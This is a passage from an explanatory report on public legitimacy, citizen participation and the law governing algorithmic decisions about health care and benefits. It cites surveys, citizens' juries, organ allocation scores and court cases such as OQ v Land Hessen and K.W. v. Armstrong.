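Critics should compare an algorithm with the procedure it replaced. If caseworkers used to decide privately, using unwritten criteria, there may have been little public debate for the algorithm to crowd out.

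### What would show that debate shrank

Suppose ten states introduce a new home care algorithm in the same year, while ten similar states keep their old procedures. Researchers could collect statements from hearings, public comments and news reports for two years before the change and two years after. Readers would then sort the statements into those about who should get care or how much to spend and those about whether the assessments were accurate, without knowing which state a statement came from or whether it was made before or after the change.

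The researchers could then compare the change in the two groups of states, as others have done for Medicare's prior authorisation pilot. The answer depends on what they count, as these invented figures show:

| | Statements about who should get care, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| States with the new algorithm | 60 out of 100 | 140 out of 400 |
| Other states | 55 out of 100 | 50 out of 100 |

Discussion of who should get care falls from 60% to 35% of all statements where the algorithm is introduced and from 55% to 50% elsewhere, an estimated effect of −25 − (−5) = −20 percentage points. But the number of such statements rises by 80 in the first group and falls by 5 in the second, an effect of +85. The share falls in the first group because people talk much more about accuracy. To show that technical disputes had displaced debate about who should get care, researchers would need to find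 that the number of these statements had fallen as well as their share.

Researchers would also have to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of budget cuts. Missouri redesigned its scoring after a decision to cut spending, and a cut can anger the public whatever tool the state uses. The two groups of states should therefore have made similar cuts. There may be no states left without a tool, because Osman and colleagues report that every state uses some automated tool for home care, under a broad definition that includes tables and decision guides. Comparing states that replaced their tools at different times would be more practical but provide weaker evidence.

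The other claims need different measures. To test the claim about the agenda, researchers could list the options people raised before an output appeared and check which ones officials still discussed afterwards. To test the claim about responsibility, they could examine whether officials explain refusals with reasons that voters can challenge, such as "we cover people who need help with three tasks because our budget can't stretch to two", or say only that the applicant scored 7.

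An experiment could isolate the effect of seeing an output. Researchers could give 40 groups of citizens the same budget and descriptions of people who need care. Half of the groups, chosen at random, would also see a ranking from a scoring formula. If those groups considered fewer options or spent less time on who deserves priority than the others, the ranking would be the likely cause. The groups would have no contractors to defer to and no voters to face, so researchers would learn little about how officials avoid blame.

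A state about to replace its algorithm could make the larger study possible by keeping full records of its hearings. It could also publish each draft with an estimate of how many people the draft would exclude, and who they are. In Missouri, the public learned that number only because outsiders had the data to calculate it.

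## What do citizens accept, and can they set the values?

People who can see an algorithm's rules and effects may still object to what it decides, or to a machine deciding at all. Survey experiments try to separate these two objections. Other projects ask citizens to choose the values that a system will apply.

### Vaccines for teachers or prisoners

*Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations?* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) describes a survey of 1,602 people in spring 2021, when vaccine was still scarce in Germany. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which either a computer system or the expert commission that advises Germany on vaccination had drawn up a plan to vaccinate either teachers or prisoners first. Participants then rated the decision's legitimacy from 1 to 5.

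Participants had already rated how much they wanted each group to get early vaccination, with teachers averaging 4.31 out of 5 and prisoners 2.09. Putting prisoners first lowered the legitimacy rating by 0.66 points, a standardised effect of −0.28, which the researchers call medium.

Contrary to their expectation, Lünich and Kieslich found that people who trusted the decision-maker didn't mind an unwelcome decision any less, whether the system or the commission had made it. The paper doesn't report whether people rated the system's decisions lower overall than the commission's, so this finding doesn't show that they are indifferent to who decides. Asked separately whether computer systems are a good way to distribute vaccines, people gave an average answer of 2.88, close to the middle of the scale.

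### Who should set the EU budget?

In an earlier experiment, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (Starke and Lünich, 2020), 572 people each read one of three short texts about the European Union's annual budget. In the first, politicians decided the budget, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, politicians passed a budget that the system had suggested. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending.

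The table shows how much the two arrangements with AI differed from politicians deciding alone, in points on a five-point scale. An effect size r of 0 means no difference, and researchers usually call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

| What participants rated | System alone | System suggests, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.49 (r = 0.25) | −0.26 (r = 0.13) |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | No significant difference |
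| Chance of reaching the budget's goals | −0.22 (r = 0.11) | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of the decision | −0.35 (r = 0.15) | No significant difference |

The system deciding alone did worse than the existing process on every measure, though the effects were fairly small. When politicians were in charge of it, the system did about as well as the existing process on three measures, but people still thought it gave citizens less say. The existing process itself averaged only 1.90 out of 5 on citizens' say.

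A finding of no significant difference doesn't prove that two arrangements are equally acceptable. For example, the shared arrangement scored between the other two on the chance of reaching the goals, and its score didn't differ significantly from either. The participants were unpaid volunteers from a panel that doesn't represent the population, and 59% had been through higher education. They may also feel differently about a distant budget than about their own treatment.

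### Later studies

Newer research suggests that people can like what AI does for a government and still feel they are losing control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) presented 1,201 people in the UK with scenarios about government use of AI. It measured trust in government separately from the feeling that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect people's lives. Scenarios about efficiency gains raised trust but lowered people's sense of control. When the scenarios drew attention to the risks of handing over decisions, trust fell as well. A health ministry that surveyed only trust might therefore miss a growing feeling among citizens that they are losing control.

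Attitudes also differ between executives and workers. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, cites a 2020 survey covering 142 countries in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers. It also reports evidence that more human involvement and a way to appeal could improve people's views.

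In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) tested whether people accept a decision more readily after hearing from people with different views. An AI interviewer collected people's experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed them beside predictions of who would support the policy. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, the display raised perceived legitimacy, trust and understanding of other people's views, even though every participant faced decisions they had opposed.

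### Why perceived legitimacy isn't legitimacy

Legitimacy is the right to decide, while perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has that right. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) quotes a definition of legitimacy as a belief held by citizens, "whether warranted or not". By that definition, the experiments measure legitimacy directly. But the belief can be mistaken, and people may accept a decision they have been deceived about.

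A vaccine-booking system in Bavaria shows how little people may know about a system when they come to believe it is legitimate. According to Lünich and Kieslich, the system gave appointments to older people first. Some younger people, such as medical staff, were also in the priority group, so the software assigned each of them a random age between 80 and 100. About 95% of these ages were above 80, which put nearly all the younger people ahead of actual 80-year-olds. Few 80-year-olds got appointments, and officials had to contact them by hand. A survey taken before anyone noticed the error could have found that people considered the system legitimate.

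People can also be wrong to withhold approval. Prisoners were at high risk from COVID-19, and an allocation doesn't become improper because the public dislikes the people it helps. Lünich and Kieslich's survey makes this problem worse by asking participants whether they accepted, agreed with, were satisfied with and recognised the decision. Someone who wanted teachers to go first could score low on agreement and satisfaction while fully accepting the commission's right to decide. Part of the 0.66-point fall may therefore reflect only dislike of the outcome.

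A ministry could misuse findings like Fulay's for the same reason. Showing other people's stories to those who lost out might help them understand why, but it might also make them accept a bad decision that nobody has changed.

Perceived legitimacy still matters, because people who reject a vaccination plan may not follow it. But it doesn't show whether the plan deserves support. To judge that, officials would have to look at how the decision was made and whether the people affected had a fair say in it.

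### Thirty Australians on AI in health care

Citizens' juries give that kind of say to a small group, who hear evidence and debate it before making recommendations. In 2023 an Australian jury considered when, if ever, health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. Carter, Aquino and colleagues (2024), who ran the jury, report in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* that they posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households and got 109 eligible replies. A recruitment agency then selected 30 of the respondents to match the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence.

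The jurors spent 15 days online and three in Sydney, and each received 1,015 Australian dollars. Four experts explained how AI works in health care, how doctors diagnose disease now, and the possible benefits and harms of AI. Jurors could question them and ask for more information. They then wrote recommendations in their own words, and the report included only recommendations with at least 24 votes.

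The jury made 15 recommendations. It wanted a national charter for AI in health care and an independent body to manage it. It said that an AI system should perform at least as well as current practice before approval, that developers should disclose the system's flaws and training data, and that patients should be able to refuse AI. The jury also called access to AI in health care a universal right, though two jurors hesitated to extend it beyond citizens and residents.

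These recommendations give a government a good deal of guidance on supervising AI, but they don't settle the trade-offs inside a system. The jury said that benefits must outweigh harms, but not how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more cancer, which a developer needs to know before setting a threshold. The organisers had asked a very broad question, and nearly a third of the jurors felt short of time.

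That figure comes from the organisers' later evaluation, *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, which found evidence that the jury had met 67 of 77 criteria. Three of the four people who assessed the evidence had helped to run the jury, so it wasn't an independent test. It did report that three jurors thought not everyone had an equal chance to speak, and that nobody told the jurors who had chosen the evidence. But the share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%.

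The evaluation also found that the officials responsible for the relevant policies hadn't committed to responding to the jury. The jury has had influence since then, but it is hard to measure. The University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* says the recommendations informed a national policy roadmap on AI in health care. The university's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare* lists two more results: a 12-member consumer panel and an invitation for Carter to join a New South Wales government taskforce to help carry out the recommendations. An editorial published with the jury's report, *Artificial intelligence in health care*, warned that its value would depend on timely implementation and continuing public involvement.

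The TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), the final report of an Australian government review of the law, covers bias, consent and transparency, which the jury had also discussed. But most people who think about health AI raise these subjects, so the overlap isn't evidence that the jury influenced the review.

### Thirty-six Britons on accuracy and explanation

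In February 2019, two juries in Manchester and Coventry considered the narrower question of whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports that the 36 jurors met for five days and received £500 each. They heard from expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position, and then chose between three imaginary systems. The first explained itself fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

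| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with criminal offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the two health cases, jurors overwhelmingly chose accuracy over explanations. They thought accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys, and that stroke patients rarely ask how a doctor reached the diagnosis. In the other two cases they wanted explanations, partly so that a rejected applicant or an offender could learn what to change.

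One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". That is a good argument for a patient who gets a kidney, but a patient who keeps missing out has more reason to ask why, as the younger patients who complained about the UK's liver score did. The jurors might have voted differently if the scenario had described someone the system passed over.

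The selection of witnesses also weakens the comparison between health and other fields, as van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge. The health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, but the witnesses on jobs and crime were people who would use the systems, and none had lost a job to an algorithm. The organisers also set accuracy levels that would make the choice between accuracy and explanation clear. Sometimes a simpler model is as accurate as an opaque one, and no such choice is needed.

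The British juries had an advantage over the Australian one because one of their funders could use their findings. That funder, the Information Commissioner's Office, is the UK's regulator of information rights and was working with the Alan Turing Institute on guidance for explaining AI decisions. The guidance drew on the juries' findings and tells organisations to consider the context in which they use AI. This is consistent with the juries' votes, which are evidence against a single rule for every field.

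Ireland's jury reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Its 24 members met between September and December 2024 and made 25 recommendations, based on the belief that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans", according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). The jury also wrote to ministers asking for an independent regulator and commissioner, as TechCentral.ie's *Citizens’ jury calls for regulation in AI for healhcare* (2025) reports.

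The two results are compatible. The British jurors were choosing between automated systems and could still expect a doctor to deliver the decision and answer questions, which they considered part of the doctor's job. But how a jury's answer can be used depends largely on the question the organisers ask. A minister could quote the British vote to support automating kidney matching, or the Irish report to oppose it.

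### Giving each criterion a weight

A scoring system needs numbers, and the US transplant network has asked people for them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for sharing out donated organs. When it redesigned its system for lungs, it ran an exercise in which professionals, patients and members of the public compared criteria two at a time and stated how much more important one was than the other. A participant who considers urgency one and a half times as important as expected benefit gives urgency this share of the weight:

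1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 1) = 0.6

The network combined the answers, and a committee considered them alongside simulations of different weights. The resulting lung score, in use since March 2023, has 100 points. Urgency and expected survival after a transplant count for 25 each. Access for particular groups, mostly children, counts for another 25. Biological features that make a match hard to find count for 15, and the ease of getting the lungs to the patient counts for 10.

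The weights are public, so anyone can argue that urgency and survival shouldn't count equally. The network can also correct the score. Within months, patients with blood type O were receiving fewer transplants than the designers had intended, so the network changed how the score awards points for blood type.

Combining people's weights can produce odd results, however. Ana, Ben and Carla, three invented participants, divide the weight between urgency and expected benefit. Patient A scores 9 for urgency and 5 for benefit, and patient B scores 5 for urgency and 9 for benefit. Each patient's total is:

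score = (weight on urgency × urgency) + (weight on benefit × benefit)

| | Weight on urgency | Weight on benefit | Patient A | Patient B | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.65 | 0.35 | 7.6 | 6.4 | A |
| Ben | 0.60 | 0.40 | 7.4 | 6.6 | A |
| Carla | 0.10 | 0.90 | 5.4 | 8.6 | B |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 | 6.8 | 7.2 | B |

Two of the three participants would treat patient A first, but the average puts patient B first. It also gives urgency and benefit nearly equal weight, which none of the participants wanted. Ana and Ben lean towards urgency, and Carla cares almost only about benefit.

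Averaging takes account of how strongly Carla feels, which a majority vote would ignore, but it also rewards exaggeration. If her real weight on urgency were 0.35, the average would be 0.53 and patient A would go first, so she could get the order she prefers by claiming 0.10. The median, or middle, weight is 0.60 in both cases and gives the same result as a majority vote. A network that collects weights therefore has to make another value judgement about how to combine them.

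### Which patient would you choose?

Comparing criteria in the abstract is hard, so Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked people to choose between patients. Their 2018 paper, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, concerns kidney exchanges, in which patients swap donors because their own willing donors have an incompatible blood or tissue type. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie.

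The team wanted to break those ties according to public values. They first asked people which characteristics should matter, then recruited others online to choose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and general health. From the choices they estimated a weight for each type of patient, using a standard model:

chance of choosing the first patient = weight of the first ÷ (weight of the first + weight of the second)

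If people choose a young light drinker over an older one 80% of the time, the younger patient's type gets four times the weight of the older one's, because 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8. The algorithm still maximises the number of transplants, but among equally large sets it picks the one with the highest total weight. In simulations, the types that people favoured got more kidneys and the others got fewer, but the total number of transplants did not fall.

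Even when public values are used only to break ties, they may decide the outcome for the patients involved. In a straight tie between those two types, the younger patient would be chosen every time, although one person in five would have chosen the older one. A lottery weighted four to one in the younger patient's favour would reflect the split in opinion more faithfully and leave the older patient some chance.

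The participants also gave less weight to heavy drinkers, just as the Germans gave prisoners lower priority than teachers. The public may hold values that a health service shouldn't act on. Federal officials had a similar objection to the telephone survey used for Oregon's list.

### An AI mediator

Choosing between patients on a screen takes a few minutes and involves no discussion. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* defines deliberation as mutual communication, in which people give reasons, listen and sometimes change their minds. By that standard, averaging preferences isn't deliberation, however many people take part. Carla never has to explain to Ana why urgency should count for so little, and Ana has no chance to tell Carla about a patient who would die waiting.

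Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to get some of that exchange at a larger scale. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), they describe a system that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who wanted experts, politicians and the public to question one another. It works with small groups:

1. Each person writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
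2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predictions.
4. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements took account of the minority's criticisms. The team also tried the system with a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to resemble the British population.

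A lead of six points over an even split is small, although a system that only matched human mediators could still serve many more groups. Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, raised a larger concern in The Guardian. Participants wrote to the machine and not to one another, so they had little chance to hear how a policy had affected somebody else. She added that some minorities may be too small to influence a group's statement, yet suffer most from the result.

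The system also doesn't check facts. If four people in a group of five wrongly believe that a vaccine causes infertility, it may write a statement that they can all endorse. The experiments mainly measured agreement and approval, so they have the same limitation as the surveys of perceived legitimacy. A health ministry could guard against shared errors by giving participants evidence first, as the juries did, and could use Fulay's method to let them hear one another's experiences.

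### Who takes part, and who has to listen

Only 1.8% of invited Australian households sent an eligible reply, so the jurors were probably more interested in the subject than the general public. Matching them to the population by age and education can't fully correct for that. The British organisers also matched jurors' existing views on automation to a national survey, but they recruited 89% of their jurors through a job website.

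Even a random jury will often miss small groups. If 1% of people have a particular disease, the chance that a jury of 30 includes none of them is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. This may not matter much for a general question about AI, but it matters a great deal for the weights in a kidney score, because the people whose lives depend on the result are a tiny share of the public. Organisers can reserve places for patients or call them as witnesses. Reserved places give patients votes as well as a hearing, which some people will consider unfair to everyone else who pays for the service.

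These groups' decisions seldom bind officials. The Australian jury could only recommend, and the British juries informed guidance that other people wrote. The lung weights do bind hospitals, but a committee chose the final numbers after hearing from participants. Abiri proposes a much stronger role for the public, who would help write a "constitution" of principles that developers would have to use in training every leading AI model within a country. He calls this a thought experiment, and it assumes that training can make a model follow such principles reliably. General principles would also not settle how much weight to give urgency relative to benefit.

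Thirty unelected people shouldn't be able to commit a health budget on their own, so a jury's conclusions shouldn't bind officials completely. The case for binding officials to an average of online answers is even weaker. But if officials can ignore a jury without comment, they can also commission one for show and quote only the parts they like.

A health service could avoid both problems by stating its terms before it recruits anyone. It could promise to adopt a jury's weights unless doing so would break the law or exceed the budget, and to publish its reasons within three months if it changes the weights. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, which supported the Australian jury, promised only to respond publicly and send its response to every juror. The college doesn't run Australia's hospitals, and none of the bodies that do had made even that promise.

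## What does the law require?

People have the strongest legal rights when a system makes a decision about them personally, such as whether they qualify for home care. Depending on where they live, they may be entitled to notice, an explanation, a human decision-maker or an appeal. People have far fewer rights when they object to a general policy that officials based on a model.

### When a score counts as a decision

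Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions. It applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects her in a similarly significant way. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person gives explicit consent. If it uses health data, a contract isn't enough, and the organisation needs either explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest. Even when an automated decision is lawful, the person must be able to give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

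An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having software produce a score and a person sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score but kept the weights secret, and said that lenders made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

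The judges wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The same reasoning could apply to a health insurer that buys scores from a software company. Suppose reviewers refuse treatment to 98 of every 100 patients with a low score. The score is then probably a decision under Article 22, even though a reviewer signs every letter. If they refuse 60, the answer is much less clear. The court set no percentage, and Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders use the scores. Judges would need similar evidence about each insurer and would also need to know what the reviewers did, because reviewers who read every file carefully might agree with a very good score 98% of the time.

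### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a case about what that means. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, but the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

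An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought a woman should receive the formula behind her score, her value for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she had a right to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy that right. It might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result.

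A patient refused home care might be given this explanation: "You scored 7 points and needed 9. You would have qualified if the assessor had recorded that you need full help with bathing." She can check the record and appeal if it is wrong. But she still doesn't know why the threshold is 9, or why bathing counts for more than cooking. The threshold and weights are value judgements about all applicants, and an explanation of her own result doesn't give her a way to challenge them.

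Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The court ruled that a country can't decide this in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests in each case.

### The UK's looser rules

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with provisions that took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell people about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

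The rules for health data have changed much less. A significant decision that relies even partly on health data still can't be solely automated unless the person has given explicit consent, or there is both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest. A hospital can therefore automate the shortlisting of job applicants more easily than the choice of who gets an operation.

Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, subject to Parliament's approval. They could decide that signing denials in batches counts, or that it doesn't. *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, tells public bodies that review must be timely, meaningful and competent. It adds that other laws still impose duties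 of review and transparency on many decisions outside these rules.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities decide who qualifies for healthcare services and other essential benefits, or whose benefits to reduce or withdraw. The list also includes triaging emergency patients and setting priorities for sending ambulances.

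Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret an output, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to decide each case, and it sets no minimum time for review. An organisation could give a well-trained overseer 600 cases a day, although it might then struggle to show that she could oversee the system properly.

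These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the uses on the list, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as many medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The GDPR's restrictions apply in the meantime.

The AI Act may not cover some simple formulas, because its definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only carry out rules written by people. If a European government adopted Missouri's points system for home care, Article 22 of the GDPR could apply, but the AI Act probably wouldn't. Both laws could apply to a machine-learning model that produced the same result as the points system for every applicant.

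### Insurance coverage in the United States

Insurers in Medicare Advantage must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In early 2024 CMS explained how this rule applies to algorithms, as Maruccia reports in *Algorithms cannot decide a patient's healthcare coverage, the US government clarifies*. An insurer may use a prediction to assist a decision, but it can't end nursing or rehabilitation because of the prediction alone. It must reassess the patient and give her a "specific and detailed" explanation. If a model predicts that she will need 17 days in a nursing home, the insurer has to check on her condition before it stops paying on day 17.

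Some states have written their own rules. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and bars software from relying solely on data about groups of patients. Arizona's HB 2175 is more specific about the reviewer's work. Clinical staff must "individually review" every denial of prior authorisation, Mondaq reports, and medical directors must exercise "independent medical judgment". Maryland and Nebraska prohibit insurers from denying care based solely on AI or an algorithm.

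The wording could matter because an insurer whose doctors sign denials in a second or two might argue that it hadn't relied "solely" on software, but would find it much harder to argue that those doctors had individually reviewed each request. Arizona also bars medical directors from relying solely on recommendations from "any other source", so an insurer can't avoid the rule by claiming that its software is too simple to be AI.

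These state laws mainly help people with private insurance. Federal law generally overrides state regulation of Medicare Advantage, and states have no control over how traditional Medicare reviews claims. In June 2026, MACPAC recommended a clear federal requirement for human review of Medicaid denials, which would cover patients in every state.

Federal policy has moved in the other direction on discrimination. A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act protected against discriminatory decision-support tools, according to the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group. KFF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), published at the end of November, reports that the Trump administration has rescinded equity requirements for health AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The National Health Law Program warned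 the following month that federal AI policy threatened efforts to reform prior authorisation. The order doesn't repeal state laws, but a state that wants to copy Arizona may face a lawsuit.

### Idaho's secret budgets

The US Constitution requires due process, meaning a fair procedure, before a state takes away benefits to which a person is entitled. In a case from Idaho, federal courts have spent more than a decade working out how this requirement applies when a state uses a formula.

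Idaho's Medicaid programme pays for care that allows adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor records a person's needs, and software calculates a yearly budget from them. The software isn't AI. It starts with a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer. One woman's calculation for 2011 to 2012 began like this:

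24,476.75 − 3,190.68 (age) + 8,881.87 (living situation) = 30,167.94 dollars

In 2011 Idaho told many people that their budgets would fall and called the formula used to set them a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, represents the people affected.

A federal court blocked the cuts. On appeal, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the state argued that calculating a lower budget didn't deprive anyone of property. This argument failed, as did SCHUFA's similar argument that its score was only a step towards somebody else's decision. The appeals court held that people had a right to their benefits and that the notices were inadequate because they didn't explain why budgets had fallen.

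Judge B. Lynn Winmill examined the state's budget formula in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 records but used only 733 (21%) to build the formula, because the rest contained errors or gaps. One record listed a participant's budget as $24 million. Officials estimated that 10% to 15% of participants would get too little money, but they had never checked how many actually did.

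The state had once let staff reconsider a budget on request, and 62% of the budgets they reconsidered went up. People with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask, so this doesn't mean that 62% of all budgets were too low. The state had since abolished this procedure, and the remaining appeals were hard to use. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety", a phrase nobody had defined, and didn't have to give reasons for refusing. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian to help them. At hearings, participants couldn't use the assessor's scoring booklet to prove a mistake, because the publisher claimed that copying the booklet would harm its business.

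Winmill ruled that such an unreliable formula took people's benefits away arbitrarily and therefore violated due process. He told the state to plan improvements and regular tests, define "health and safety" in writing and give reasons when it refused a review. The state also had to let people use the relevant parts of the booklet at hearings, and make sure each person had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut. He didn't decide how much care anyone should get.

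The state agreed to build a new system, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017. Until the new system was ready, people could go back to their earlier budgets if those were higher. Idaho chose a commercial assessment and invited public comments on its plans in late 2021, according to OPEN MINDS's *Idaho Medicaid Releases Plans For A New Resource Allocation Model* (2021). But the assessment's publisher wouldn't let participants see the manual. A judge ruled in 2023 that withholding it throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho reports. The publisher then refused to work with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

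Idaho had already missed a court deadline of June 2022. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Judge Winmill held the state in contempt and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. He acknowledged the state had made serious efforts and called one of its defences a close call. In September 2025 officials were still holding public sessions on how to choose a new tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). Participants had won nearly every major ruling, but 14 years after the cuts they still didn't have the reliable system they had been promised.

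### Arkansas and the missing public comments

The Arkansas cases show that the law can also protect people who want a say in the rule. Nurses there used to decide how many hours of home care a person needed. In 2016 the state replaced their decisions with a rule-based algorithm that sorted people into groups, each with a set number of hours.

In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal court faulted the notices people received because they didn't properly explain the cuts. A separate case in the state courts, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), concerned how Arkansas had adopted the algorithm. State law required officials to tell the public about a proposed rule and invite comments. Their notice had described changes to the programme without explaining that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against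 using the algorithm on the people who had sued.

In 2018 a trial judge made the ban on the algorithm permanent unless the state adopted the rule properly. Officials tried to bring the algorithm back with an emergency rule, but the judge blocked it. In 2019 the state switched to a different assessment system that also used an algorithm. People had won the right to comment on how the state would set their hours, but officials could still choose a method that gave them fewer hours.

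The Arkansas courts treated the algorithm as a rule because it changed how the state decided everyone's hours of care. Nebraska, however, doesn't have to invite public comment on how an algorithm will apply an existing regulation. If more courts followed those in Arkansas, officials would find it harder to change a policy by changing how an algorithm scores people.

### When nobody receives a decision

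Suppose a regional health authority has 30 rural clinics and can afford only 25. A model ranks them by the number of patients they treat per dollar, and the authority closes the bottom five. A woman who now has to travel two hours to see a doctor may have lost more than someone whose insurer refuses a scan. But nobody has made a decision about her as an individual, so most of the rights described above don't help her.

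| Protection | A woman refused home care by software | A woman whose clinic closes |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies if the decision is solely automated | Doesn't apply |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems | Will apply if the software counts as AI | Probably won't apply, because ranking clinics isn't a listed use |
| US due process | Notice, reasons and a hearing if she loses an existing benefit | Generally none |
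| Public consultation | Depends on whether the algorithm counts as a rule | Depends on general law |

In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court considered an order that raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40%. It held that owners had no constitutional right to a hearing, because a government couldn't function if everyone affected by a general rule had to be heard. Their protection was their power over the people who made the rule. That is reasonable when voters know who made a choice and why, but less reassuring when officials close a clinic because of a ranking that voters have never seen.

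A general statute usually requires American federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review, but it exempts rules about public benefits. In 1971 the federal health department adopted a policy of inviting comments on many of those rules anyway, but it ended the policy in March 2025. A separate legal duty to consult applies to Medicare.

A duty to consult can entitle the people consulted to test the model behind a decision. NICE used an economic model to restrict access to a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and gave the manufacturer a version of the spreadsheet that it could read but not run. In *R (Eisai) v NICE* (2008), England's Court of Appeal held that fairness required a working version, which would let the company change the assumptions and see whether the result changed. This is a stronger right than most patients have over decisions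 about themselves, but a patients' group would need people who can run such a model to benefit from it.

Impact assessments look like the best counterexample to the claim that the law mostly protects individuals, because officials must complete them before a system decides any cases. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire about a system's likely effects and publish the results. Officials therefore have to consider how the system will affect everyone, not just one applicant who complains. Their answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and at the two highest, a person must make the final decision.

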